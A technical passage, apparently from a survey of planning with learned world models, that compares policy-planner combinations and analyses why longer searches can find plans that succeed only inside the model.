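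Similar evidence comes from Sokoban. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned without a world model or search. Its recurrent network updates its internal state several times before each move. Probes could read from this state where the agent would later walk and push boxes, and changing the state in the directions found by the probes could make the agent follow a different route. Taufeeque and colleagues found that this type of agent solves more levels if it gets extra updates before its first move, which suggests that it uses them to improve a plan. Leela's policy network has a fixed number of layers, so it can't run extra updates before a move.

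Even when a network finds the right move internally, it may not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, computed which move Leela's policy would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. The look-ahead seemed to work normally in these puzzles, and a probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. About 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

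Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe moves. They shifted the activations to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the shifted network solved 519 additional puzzles but failed 129 that the original had solved. The last layer still helps overall, since the policy was rated 2,268 with it and 1,670 without it.

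Search corrects most of these errors. On the same puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates Leela's training targets, and on average 93.1% of its visits went to the right move. A single step of look-ahead may be enough for much of this correction, because in 97% of these puzzles Leela's value estimate was higher after the right move than after the policy's choice. In Ruoss and colleagues' tests, Leela solved 88.6% of puzzles when it played the policy's top move and 95.9% when it evaluated every legal move and played the one with the best value.

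## Running the policy and the planner together

One step of look-ahead corrects many of the mistakes in Leela's policy, so a system may get most of the benefit of planning from a small amount of it. Systems commonly combine a policy and a planner in one of three ways. The planner can improve plans that the policy proposes, the world model can choose among plans from a learned generator, or a gate can decide at every step whether the policy acts alone or the planner takes over. The policy can also help keep the planner's search to actions whose outcomes the world model can predict.

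### The policy proposes and the planner refines

Dream-MPC, Spieler and Behnke's gradient planner, repeats these steps for every decision:

1. Roll out the policy through the world model five times, with some randomness, to get five plans of three actions each.
2. Mix each action with the one planned for the same moment at the previous decision, which gets a weight of 0.1.
3. Predict the outcome of each plan and compute its score.
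4. Move each plan one gradient step towards a higher score.
5. Execute the first action of the plan with the highest score.

Steps 3 and 4 take 5 × 3 = 15 model calls, and generating the proposals in step 1 takes roughly another 15. The MPPI planner in TD-MPC2 takes 9,216.

The score is

$$J = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\big(\gamma^h \hat r_h - \lambda u_h\big) + \gamma^H \hat q_H - \lambda u_H, \qquad u_h = \text{mean}(\hat q_h)\cdot\text{std}(\hat q_h).$$

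Without the terms in $u$, this is the usual sum of predicted rewards and a final value. The term $u_h$ is the average of several value networks' estimates at step $h$, multiplied by the standard deviation of those estimates. Networks trained on the same data tend to agree where they have had many examples, so disagreement suggests they have had few. With $\lambda$ = 0.01, the penalty equals one standard deviation when the average value is 100 and a tenth of a standard deviation when it is 10. The planner therefore penalises the same disagreement more where values are high. On a simulated dog-running task, episodes with more disagreement earned much less reward (a rank correlation of −0.80).

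Spieler and Behnke tested Dream-MPC on 24 tasks, eight each from DeepMind Control (DMControl), where simulated bodies balance, run or swim; Meta-World, where a robot arm handles objects; and HumanoidBench, where a humanoid has 61 controls. They used two kinds of trained models, TD-MPC2 and its variant BMPC. The TD-MPC2 policy learns to choose actions that the value networks rate highly, while the BMPC policy learns to imitate the MPPI planner.

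| Models | Method | DMControl (score) | Meta-World (success) | HumanoidBench (score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMPC | Policy alone | 706 | 83% | 428 |
| BMPC | MPPI | 711 | 58% | 769 |
| BMPC | Dream-MPC | 725 | 79% | 874 |
| TD-MPC2 | Policy alone | 367 | 38% | 224 |
| TD-MPC2 | MPPI | 657 | 67% | 761 |
| TD-MPC2 | Dream-MPC | 433 | 62% | 379 |

With BMPC's models, Dream-MPC beat MPPI in all three collections. One reaching task with scores in the thousands dominates the HumanoidBench average. Without that task, the policy averages 187, MPPI 289 and Dream-MPC 377. MPPI did better on only one HumanoidBench task, a maze (349 against 266), where small changes to the policy's route may not be enough.

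On Meta-World, BMPC's policy did best when run without planning, succeeding 83% of the time against 79% for Dream-MPC. That lead means little, because each method's 24 trained systems (eight tasks with three training runs each) either always succeeded or always failed, so the gap comes from a single system (20 successes against 19).

With TD-MPC2's weaker policy, Dream-MPC did better than the policy alone but far worse than MPPI on DMControl and HumanoidBench. One gradient step can't turn a poor plan into a good one, but MPPI samples hundreds of random plans and may find a better one among them. Dream-MPC suits systems whose policy already performs almost as well as the planner, and distillation helps produce such a policy.

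Further tests with BMPC's models separate the effects of choosing among the five plans and of the gradient step. On a humanoid running task, the policy alone scored 458, choosing the best of its five plans gave 496, and adding the gradient step gave 531. On the reaching task, the corresponding scores were 2,117, 2,362 and 4,348, so nearly all of the gain came from the gradient step. When random sequences replaced the policy's plans, the scores fell to 7 on the running task and 842 on the reaching task, even with 512 candidates and five gradient steps. On a button-pressing task, however, the gradient step lowered the success rate from 97% to 67%.

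Dream-MPC makes far fewer model calls than MPPI, but with world models this small, it was hardly faster. On a two-jointed pendulum, Dream-MPC took 18.2 milliseconds per decision and MPPI took 18.8. Making fewer calls may matter more on a small on-board computer.

### Learning how to refine a plan

Dream-MPC changes its plans by a fixed rule, whereas RP1, the planner in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, uses a network trained to make the changes. RP1 starts with all actions set to zero. In each round, it rolls the plan out through the world model, estimates how many more steps it needs to reach the goal, and computes the gradient of this estimate with respect to the actions. The network takes the plan, the estimate and the gradient as input and outputs a correction to the plan.

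The network doesn't receive the current image or the goal image, so it can't memorise which actions suit which goal and has to learn how to improve plans in general. It can also learn when not to follow the gradient. RP1 limits actions to their normal range in the recorded data, which helps keep rollouts where the model is reliable.

A value function trained on recorded runs estimates the remaining steps. This estimate replaces distance in latent space, which may not reflect how hard a goal is to reach. Suppose the current state is at (0, 0) and two goals are at (1, 0) and (0, 2), so the first is closer. If the encoder multiplied the first feature by 10 and the model adjusted to match, every prediction would be as accurate as before, but the first goal would now be five times as far away as the second. Training a model to predict well doesn't determine which scaling it learns.

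The paper compares RP1 with CEM on a task where an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. RP1 uses 9 rollouts per decision and CEM uses 9,000.

| World model | Distance to goal | CEM, latent distance | CEM, value function | RP1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 25 steps | 84.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| LeWM | 100 steps | 13.3% | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| PLDM | 25 steps | 93.3% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
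| PLDM | 100 steps | 52.0% | 49.3% | 94.0% |

For nearby goals, the value function alone was enough. For distant goals, the learned rule added a lot with both world models, and with PLDM it accounted for all of the improvement. But RP1 has to be retrained for each world model and task because the scale of the values and gradients changes.

### A generator proposes and the model checks

LeFlow, the planner that Huang and colleagues built for the world model LeWM, doesn't refine its plans at all. It generates many and keeps the best:

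1. Generate 64 paths through latent space from the current state to the goal. The generator starts each path as random noise and shapes it in 16 steps.
2. Turn each path into actions. A second network looks at two neighbouring states on the path and outputs five actions that should lead from one to the other.
3. Roll out each action sequence through LeWM, starting from the current state.
4. Execute the sequence whose predicted final state is closest to the goal.

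The third step is necessary because the generator fixes both ends of every path, so all 64 paths reach the goal, even those that no real actions could produce. Rolling out the actions shows where the model predicts they would lead. This takes 64 × 5 = 320 model calls, compared with 45,000 for CEM.

| Task | CEM | LeFlow | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 82.0% | 100.0% | 14.4× |
| PushT | 89.3% | 95.2% | 11.4× |
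| Reacher | 68.0% | 86.8% | 11.8× |
| Cube | 73.3% | 100.0% | 4.5× |

The measured times include simulating and rendering the scene, so the planner itself gained more than these speed-ups suggest.

The generated plans usually succeeded even without the world model's check, so the generator had learned most of what these tasks require. When Huang and colleagues executed the first generated plan without checking it, success fell from 87.5% to 77.0% on Reacher. On PushT it fell from 96.5% to 94.0%, a difference of five trials in 200, and on the other two tasks it stayed above 99.5%.

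Variety among the plans helps only when the plans are checked. A version of LeFlow that always predicts the same path for a given start and goal reached 83.0% on Reacher, better than one random path (77.0%) but worse than the best of 64 (87.5%). A deterministic policy may therefore be better when there is no time for rollouts.

LeFlow also worked just as well on recorded runs that its generator had not trained on. But every goal was an image from a recorded run, usually 25 steps after the start, so there was always some recorded behaviour that reached it. CEM can try to find actions that reach a goal no recording leads to, while a generator trained on recordings may not produce any suitable ones. Huang and colleagues name the short, fixed horizon as the main limitation, since model errors build up over longer paths.

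### A gate between the policy and the planner

Dream-MPC and LeFlow use the world model for every decision. Fast-TD-MPC, by Goh and colleagues, skips it when the situation is familiar. They trained a small policy to copy the actions of TD-MPC2's planner, let it run on its own, and recorded the latent states it visited. In use, a gate measures how far the current latent state $z$ is from these:

$$g(z) = (z - m)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - m),$$

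where $m$ is the average of the recorded states and $\Sigma$ their covariance, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. If $g(z)$ is below a threshold, the copied policy acts. Otherwise the MPPI planner does.

The formula measures distance relative to normal variation. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A state 2 above the average in the first feature scores $(2/2)^2 = 1$, while a state 2 above the average in the second scores $(2/0.5)^2 = 16$. Computing this takes about 0.2 milliseconds, compared with 0.4 for the copied policy and 26 for the planner.

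Goh and colleagues tested the system on 103 simulated tasks. These include tasks from DMControl and Meta-World, as well as from MyoSuite, where muscles move a simulated hand, and ManiSkill2, where a robot arm picks up and stacks objects. The table gives the average score or success rate and the average time per step. The two gates' thresholds are the 75th and 90th percentiles of the distances recorded for the copied policy.

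| Method | DMControl | Meta-World | MyoSuite | ManiSkill2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner at every step | 820, 27.3 ms | 84%, 26.9 ms | 40%, 35.5 ms | 65%, 45.9 ms |
| Copied policy alone | 623, 1.6 ms | 87%, 2.5 ms | 35%, 3.6 ms | 19%, 10.7 ms |
| Gate, 75th percentile | 823, 12.2 ms | 85%, 18.7 ms | 37%, 26.6 ms | 47%, 23.3 ms |
| Gate, 90th percentile | 785, 6.5 ms | 85%, 12.2 ms | 37%, 22.6 ms | 32%, 16.0 ms |
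| Planner at every 2nd step | 813, 14.4 ms | 86%, 14.7 ms | 45%, 19.3 ms | 60%, 28.4 ms |
| Planner at every 5th step | 743, 6.6 ms | 85%, 7.3 ms | 40%, 9.8 ms | 38%, 17.6 ms |

The gate works best on DMControl, where the 75th-percentile version matched the full planner in less than half the time. On Meta-World the gate isn't needed, because the copied policy is as good as the planner. It still called the planner on 66% of steps, because it detects unfamiliar states rather than states where planning would help. On ManiSkill2 the copied policy is too weak, and every version of the gate succeeded less often than the planner. The ManiSkill2 figures come from only four tasks and have very wide margins of error (±54 points for the planner).

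How often the planner runs depends on more than the threshold's percentile. A threshold at the 75th percentile would send 25% of the copied policy's own states to the planner, but the actual share on DMControl was 40%, probably because the planner's actions lead to states that the policy doesn't reach by itself.

The times in the table are averages. A step with planning still takes at least 26 milliseconds, so the gate saves computation but doesn't help a robot that must always act within 10 milliseconds.

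A familiar state can also be a bad one. If the copied policy often falls over, the gate may classify lying on the ground as familiar and leave the policy in control. On a task where a two-legged robot runs backwards, the planner scored 941 and the policy 100. The 90th-percentile gate scored 637, with large differences between training runs. A second version of the gate counts a state as familiar only if the reward there was at least as high as the planner's average at the same moment. This version saved time on MyoSuite, with 39% success at 15.7 milliseconds, but not on DMControl, where it took 10.8 milliseconds and scored 784.

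### Gating or planning at a fixed rate

Planning at every second or fifth step is a useful comparison because it needs no gate. On DMControl, the gate scored 785 at 6.5 milliseconds and the fixed rate scored 743 at 6.6, so choosing when to plan evidently matters there. Elsewhere, a fixed rate was as good or better. On MyoSuite, planning at every tenth step matched the full planner's 40% success rate in 6.6 milliseconds, while the 90th-percentile gate called the planner on 60% of steps and succeeded slightly less often.

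The gate has a clearer advantage when conditions change. Goh and colleagues disturbed the simulations with noisy observations and actions, sudden kicks, altered gravity and random forces, all at once. On DMControl, the planner's score fell to 616 and the copied policy's to 405. The 90th-percentile gate scored 586 at 13.6 milliseconds, about level with planning at every second step (577 at 14.5). But the gate had raised its planning share from 18% to 45% under the disturbances, and in undisturbed runs it took less than half as long as the fixed schedule.

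The extra planning did not help on Meta-World, where all methods fell to between 47% and 51% even though the gate's planning share rose from 39% to 82%. The gate also detects an unfamiliar state only after the robot has entered it.

Giving unfamiliar states to the planner probably works here because the states are unfamiliar only to the copied policy. The world model learned from all of TD-MPC2's training, including early failures that a skilled policy no longer repeats. The disturbances were also mild, with changes in gravity of about 5%. A world model is least reliable where it has little data, so in a situation outside the model's own training data, the planner may be no safer than the policy.

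### What the policy protects the search from

In tree search, the policy prior saves time by directing simulations to promising actions. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) found in *What model does MuZero learn?* that the prior also protects the search from the model's errors. They trained MuZero on balancing a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and the Atari game Breakout, with 20 or 30 training runs for each. They compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total reward the sequence earned.

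For MuZero's own behaviour, the predictions were almost exact over a few steps and got worse with each further step. To test other behaviour, He and colleagues evaluated every sequence of four actions, or eight in Cart Pole, and ranked them by how likely MuZero was to choose them. In all three tasks, the model's error was larger for less likely sequences. This pattern seemed to get stronger with training, possibly because a trained system varies its actions less and so collects less data about the alternatives.

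Models from early in training also mispredicted the returns of the better policies that the same system learned later, at least in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. Searching longer doesn't help in that case, because the model doesn't predict a higher return for the better behaviour.

He and colleagues then removed the prior by giving every action the same probability. They also replaced the value network with random rollouts through the model, so that the results would depend on the model alone. Without the prior, the search worked to some extent in Cart Pole, but much less well than the same search with the exact rules, and it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the prior, planning improved on the policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than planning with the exact rules did, and in Breakout it never beat the policy.

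Extra simulations largely made up for the lack of a prior when the search used the exact rules, but they closed the gap much more slowly when it used the learned model. This suggests that the prior not only saves time but also keeps the search on paths where the learned model is more accurate. A direct measurement in Cart Pole supports this explanation, since prediction errors were smaller on the paths searched with the prior than on those searched without it.

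The random rollouts make this test harsher than MuZero's usual conditions. In Lunar Lander they could run for 128 steps, although training had covered only ten, and a value network would have replaced most of those steps. But Hamrick and colleagues' tests of breadth-first search suggest that value networks are also inaccurate in states the policy rarely visits, so a search without a prior could fail because of either long rollouts or inaccurate values.

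### Decoding MuZero's imagined states

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) made these errors visible in *Demystifying MuZero Planning* by training MuZero together with a decoder, a network that turns latent states back into pictures of the game. They did this for 9 × 9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. Adding the decoder made little difference to how well MuZero played.

In the board games, the decoded positions were accurate for the first few imagined moves and blurred by the twentieth. In the Atari games, small moving objects were the least accurate. The ghosts in Ms. Pacman were blurred, and the ball in Breakout was missing even before the model had predicted anything. The latent state may still represent the ball, because the decoder may fail to draw a few pixels, and the system could hardly have played well without some information about the ball.

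The decoded pictures were also worse for positions from early in training, which a skilled player no longer reaches. The model had once trained on such positions, so it apparently lost accuracy on them as its training data shifted to other positions.

Guei and colleagues also decoded a complete search tree from Gomoku. The tree contained impossible positions, such as a stone placed on an occupied point, and moves made after the game was over. In one branch, White completed five in a row after Black had already won, and the predicted value still correctly favoured Black. Value predictions stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of a game.

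MuZero plays well despite these errors partly because the search averages many value estimates. If four estimates are wrong by 0.3, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.2, their average is exactly right. In Go, averaging values along an imagined line of play gave a much smaller error than using a single value. In Pong it made no difference, because the errors were mostly in the same direction.

Averaging is a weaker safeguard in a real search than in this measurement, because the search returns more often to branches that look good and so gives overestimates more weight than underestimates. This may be why scores in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell once the search used thousands of simulations, although Go and Gomoku programs kept improving with more simulations and Pong scores stayed the same.

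### The cost of staying close to the policy

A prior that steers the search away from the model's errors also steers it away from good actions that the policy seldom takes. Suppose the model correctly predicts that one familiar action is worth 0.5. The other 100 actions are unfamiliar and worth 0, but the model's errors for them have a standard deviation of 0.3. The highest prediction among them will be about 0.75, so a search without a prior would choose that action and get 0.

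A prior works much like a penalty on unfamiliar actions. With a penalty of 0.5, the misleading action drops to 0.25 and the search correctly chooses the familiar one. But if one of the unfamiliar actions were really worth 0.9, it would drop to about 0.4 and the search would reject it too. A penalty between 0.25 and 0.4 would usually rule out the misleading action and keep the good one, but choosing that penalty requires knowing how large the model's errors are.

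Spieler and Behnke's tests show that a badly scaled uncertainty penalty can sharply lower scores. When they added their penalty to MPPI with TD-MPC2's models, the average score on DMControl hardly changed (657 to 652), but the score on the humanoid reaching task fell from 5,037 to 399. The penalty grows with the predicted value, and this task has by far the highest scores, so the penalty may have been too strong there. With BMPC's models, the same penalty raised the score on a balancing task from 489 to 778.

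Staying close to the policy does more harm during training, because the system collects no data on actions it never tries. When Spieler and Behnke also trained with Dream-MPC, it matched or beat MPPI on simpler tasks but scored lower on the running dog, which has 38 controls. To find out why, they trained TD-MPC2 on this task without any planner and used its value networks to evaluate runs by BMPC's much stronger policy. The networks gave nearly the same low value to every run, good or bad. After training with MPPI, which randomly samples more varied actions, the networks still underestimated the runs, but by much less.

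Removing the prior would not solve this, since an early model can't identify much better behaviour even when the search generates it. The system has to try unfamiliar actions in the real environment or an accurate simulator and train the model on the results. It therefore makes sense to loosen the prior during training, when a failed attempt at least adds data, and to keep it tight when failures have serious consequences. BMPC does something similar by raising the minimum standard deviation of its policy from 0.05 to about 0.14 when the planner computes new training targets.

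## Plans that succeed only inside the model

A learned planner can return a bad plan for three reasons. A *prediction error* occurs when the world model predicts the wrong outcome. A *scoring error* occurs when the model predicts the right outcome, but the outcome's score is too high. A *search error* occurs when the planner misses a plan that the model would have scored better. Cai and colleagues use the term "ranking error" for both prediction and scoring errors.

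More search reduces search errors but tends to make prediction and scoring errors more harmful. The table gives an example of each kind of error for a planner that minimises the distance to a goal image.

| Failure | Example | Usual effect of more search |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | The model predicts a cost of 2, and the cost after execution is 10 | Harmful |
| Scoring error | The cost is 2 both in the prediction and after execution, but the block is still crooked | Harmful |
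| Search error | The planner returns a plan with a cost of 8, although the model would have given another plan a cost of 2 | Helpful |

A scoring error can occur even with perfect predictions. Suppose each centimetre between the pusher and its place in the goal image adds 1 to the cost, while a 10-degree error in the block's angle adds 0.5. A plan that leaves the block 10 degrees off and the pusher exactly in place then beats a plan that straightens the block but leaves the pusher a centimetre off. A longer search will place the pusher more precisely and leave the block as it is.

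*Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) measures prediction errors by comparing the predicted costs of candidate plans with their true costs, much as the model-simulator gap does. This test can't reveal scoring errors, because both costs come from the same encoder, so the paper measures success at the physical task separately. It also notes that a correlation over all candidates can be misleading, because CEM acts only on those with the lowest costs.

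### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a planner chooses among plans that are all equally good, and its estimates of their value have independent, normally distributed errors that average zero. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest one is probably highest because of its error. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse* that a decision-maker who always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed.

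With three equally good options, the chosen one looks 0.85 standard deviations better than it is, and with ten it looks 1.54 better. For larger numbers, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give the formula

$$\big(0.2069 \ln \ln n + 0.942\big)^4,$$

where $n$ is the number of options. The best of 300 plans, one round of CEM in DINO-WM, would look about 2.9 standard deviations better than it is. The best of 9,000, the total over 30 rounds, would look about 3.8 better.

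*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof of the bias that requires only unbiased estimates, not a normal distribution. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which is zero on average.

The figures of 2.9 and 3.8 are only a rough guide for a real planner, because all of the assumptions behind them fail to some degree:

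- **Plans are not equally good.** Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, calculate the effect for three options whose true values lie a fixed distance apart. With a distance of one standard deviation of the error, the expected overestimate falls from 0.85 to 0.54, and the best option wins 73% of the time. With a distance of three, the overestimate is only 0.07.
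- **Errors are not independent.** One model evaluates all the plans, so similar plans tend to have similar errors. The 9,000 sequences in a CEM search cluster around a moving average, so they contain far fewer than 9,000 independent errors.
- **Errors may not be normal.** A few unusual action sequences can lead the model to a prediction that is completely wrong, and a larger search is more likely to include one of them.
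- **The samples depend on earlier results.** Each round of CEM samples near the plans that looked best in the round before. If they looked good because of an error, the next round searches for more plans with that error. This can produce larger overestimates than 9,000 independent samples would.

### From disappointment to worse plans

The optimiser's curse explains why a plan turns out worse than predicted. It doesn't by itself explain why a longer search would find a worse plan than a shorter one. Suppose the plans' true values vary with a standard deviation of $\tau$ and the errors, independently, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, both normally distributed. Then the fraction

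$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

of any predicted advantage is real on average. If $\tau$ and $\sigma$ are both 1, the best of 300 plans looks about 4.1 better than the average plan and is really about 2.0 better. The best of 9,000 looks about 5.4 better and is really 2.7 better. The disappointment has grown, but so has the true value.

More search lowers the true value of the chosen plan when the highest scores come mainly from rare but very large errors, as with a verifier that occasionally rates a wrong step above every right one. If one plan in a thousand is worthless but scores higher than all the others, a search of 300 plans selects a worthless one 26% of the time, and a search of 9,000 almost always does.

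Model errors also matter more as a search converges. In the first round, some plans lead away from the goal and others towards it, and even an inaccurate model can distinguish them. By the twentieth round, the remaining plans are similar, so $\tau$ is small. If $\sigma$ hasn't shrunk as much, the model's errors determine which plans survive.

### Deeper search in game trees

Researchers found similar behaviour in games over four decades ago. A chess program of that time searched to a fixed depth, estimated the value of each position there, and passed these estimates back up the tree using *minimax*, which assumes that each player chooses the move that is best for them. The rules of chess are exact, so the program makes no errors in predicting the position after each move, but its value estimates can be wrong.

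Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, proved that in an infinite class of games, searching deeper makes minimax choose more and more randomly, unless the search reaches the end of the game. This happens because all the moves increasingly often get the same value, so the program has to choose at random. In the simplest of these games, every position has two moves, and when only one is right, the probability of choosing it approaches 50% as the search gets deeper.

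Nau's proof assumes that errors in different positions are independent. In real games, a position and its successor usually have similar values, and programs tend to misjudge them in similar ways. Nau noted that the effect doesn't seem to occur in chess or checkers as a whole. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) shows that a more realistic model of errors is enough to eliminate the effect.

The effect does occur in parts of real games, however. In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) found it in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. *Thinking Too Much* investigates it in pathfinding on maps from computer games, so the effect doesn't require an opponent.

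MCTS can also make worse decisions when it searches more. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, tested it on artificial games in which every position is either won or lost. They varied the *critical rate*, the probability that, in a won position, a move other than the one known to be right leads to a lost position. Their search had no policy prior and used the same kind of selection rule as WorldPlanner. With a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse decisions at every setting they tried. With a critical rate of 0.5, this almost never happened.

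Averaging causes much of the problem. The table covers a game with two moves per position and a critical rate of 1, in which the player to move can win. It shows the share of later positions that this player can still win, calculated from Nguyen and Ramanujan's model.

| Moves from the current position | After the right move | After the wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 25% |
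| 4 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 37.5% | 31.3% |

The difference halves with each level. If the search explores widely, most of its simulations end deep in the tree, where the two moves look almost the same on average. Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that this can happen even when every position is evaluated perfectly. Their proof requires an extremely large exploration constant, about 330 for 100 simulations, but much smaller constants were enough in their experiments.

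They also used the chess program Stockfish to estimate critical rates in chess, and found rates above 0.9 in 40% to 50% of the sampled positions. They didn't test whether MCTS gets worse with more search in chess. A strong policy prior should help there, because it keeps the simulations on a few sensible lines, which prevents the broad averaging. Still, if a planner gets worse with more simulations, its world model may not be the cause.

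### How CEM loses problems it had solved

Tian and colleagues tested how longer searches affect planning with learned world models. They ran CEM with its usual 300 samples and 30 rounds, but executed the current plan after every round, each time from the original starting state. Each plan's 25 actions ran without replanning, so the result depended on a single search. They tested DINO-WM on 148 problems from Wall, where a point has to pass through a door, and LeWM on 200 problems each from the two-room task and the cube task.

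On Wall, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The decline was much smaller on the other tasks, from 68% to 64% with the cube and from 80% to 77% in the two rooms. Over the search, the predicted cost fell by a factor of 30 to 200 on all three tasks.

Planners can be compared by their *adversarial rate*, which is the share of problems that a planner's final plan fails, out of those the planner solved after at least one round. On Wall, CEM solved 122 problems after at least one round, but its final plan failed 64 of them, a rate of 52%. In every case where the two plans could be compared, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost. The search had found a working plan and replaced it with one that the model scored as better, so these failures were not search errors.

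Tian and colleagues measured this rate for thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems solved earlier. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. The high rates occurred with both CEM and MPPI, and with all three world models (DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM).

Even when the adversarial rate is high, stopping after a particular round might not recover all the lost problems. CEM had a successful plan for 76% of the cube problems after at least one round, but for no more than 68% after any single round. Plans close to the success threshold can succeed after one round and fail after the next, and each such failure in the final round raises the rate.

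Model errors had more influence on the predicted costs of plans in later rounds. Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidate plans from the same round on Wall and compared their predicted and true costs. After 10 rounds, the difference in true cost between two candidates was, on average, 85% of the predicted difference. After 20 rounds, it was only 44%. If the errors were independent of the true costs, their variance would have risen from about a fifth of the variance in true cost to slightly above it.

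With a share of 44%, the candidate with the lower predicted cost would still be the better choice on average. The losses presumably come from problems where the share was much lower, or from the few candidates with the lowest predicted costs.

The number of rounds also seems to matter more than the number of samples. Tripling the samples per round changed success on Wall from 39% to 45%, whereas doubling the rounds lowered it to 28%. The optimiser's curse for independent samples doesn't easily explain this difference, because it predicts a larger bias in both cases. The results fit better with a search that repeatedly moves towards the same error.

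### Why the bad plans are hard to recognise

Some of the failing plans on Wall contained larger actions than any in the training data. Limiting actions to the recorded range raised success on Wall from 39% to 52%, but lowered it from 64% to 61% with the cube and from 77% to 70% in the two rooms. With the cube, only 3% of the actions had been outside the range, and the adversarial rate stayed at 16%. Even actions within the range can form a sequence that the model mispredicts.

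Tian and colleagues then looked for a score that would separate failing plans from successful ones. They report each score's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random failing plan as more suspicious than a random successful one. Random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect detector has 1.

| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance of the predicted end from the nearest training example | 0.47 | 0.46 |
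| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest planned action | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the recorded range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The predicted end of a failing plan looked as normal as a real image in all but one case on Wall and in 95% of cases with the cube. This happens because the search selects actions whose predicted result resembles the goal, and the goal is an ordinary state. A novelty score applied to the prediction therefore tends to be low, even when the actions would never lead to the goal.

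### The faulty labels on Wall

Most of the failures on Wall came from an avoidable error in the training data, which contain both images and recorded positions of the point. In the images, the point moves two units for each unit of action, but in the recorded positions it moves only one. DINO-WM learned both, so it underestimated by half how far an action changes the position. Its validation loss looked normal because the validation data contained the same error.

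When Tian and colleagues corrected the positions with the simulator and continued training the model, CEM's success rose from 39% to 82% and its adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5%. The same amount of extra training on the original labels left success at 42% in a test of 50 problems, so the improvement came from the correction.

The large decline on Wall is therefore weak evidence about how CEM behaves with a well-trained model. Four of the seven combinations with high adversarial rates are on Wall. But with LeWM, the cube task and Reacher, which uses a two-jointed arm, had rates of 16% to 47%, and Tian and colleagues don't attribute those to faulty labels.

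A lower validation loss doesn't guarantee fewer adversarial plans. The released LeWM model for the two-room environment used inaccurate averages and variances to rescale its features. Recomputing them lowered the validation loss from 0.066 to 0.012, but CEM's adversarial rate rose from 7% to 10%. The loss averages over recorded behaviour, while the planner searches for the action sequences for which the model predicts the best outcomes.

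### Why CEM showed no gap on PointMaze

Agrawal and colleagues found almost no model-simulator gap with CEM on PointMaze. This is consistent with the results of Tian and colleagues, who tested CEM on the same task with the same world model and found that its final plans solved all 50 of their problems. The two papers conflict only if one generalises from PointMaze to CEM as a whole.

Standard benchmarks can hide the problem on other tasks too. DINO-WM's released planner for Wall stops after 10 rounds, just before success starts to fall, and then replans. With this procedure, CEM solved 88% of the Wall problems after two plans, even with the faulty labels.

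### Checking a plan against its own prediction

A penalty can improve the search if it is higher for bad plans on average, even though no score reliably identified a bad plan. Tian and colleagues use an *inverse-dynamics model*, a small network trained on real recorded transitions to infer which action led from one state to the next. The planner rolls out its actions, the network infers actions from the predicted states, and the planner penalises any mismatch between the two sets of actions. Tian and colleagues call this the *round-trip check*.

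DINO-WM and LeWM predict one state for every five actions, so the individual actions cannot be recovered. Suppose a point moves 1 centimetre to the right. It may have moved entirely in the first action, entirely in the last, or by 0.2 centimetres in each of the five. The best guess for each action is the average, 0.2, so a check of individual actions would penalise the first two plans even though they are correct. The five actions add up to 1 centimetre in all three plans. In the two rooms, a network could predict the sum of the five actions almost perfectly, but it predicted individual actions no better than guessing their average would.

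The check therefore compares sums:

$$r = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big\lVert b_t - g(\hat z_t, \hat z_{t+1})\big\rVert^2, \qquad C_{\text{new}} = C_{\text{pred}} + \beta\, r\,\frac{\text{std}(C_{\text{pred}})}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

$H$ is the number of five-action blocks, $b_t$ is the sum of the planned actions in block $t$, and $g$ is the sum the network infers. The planner minimises $C_{\text{new}}$ instead of the usual predicted cost, $C_{\text{pred}}$. The two standard deviations (std), taken over the current candidates, put the mismatch $r$ on the same scale as the cost, so only the weight $\beta$ needs tuning.

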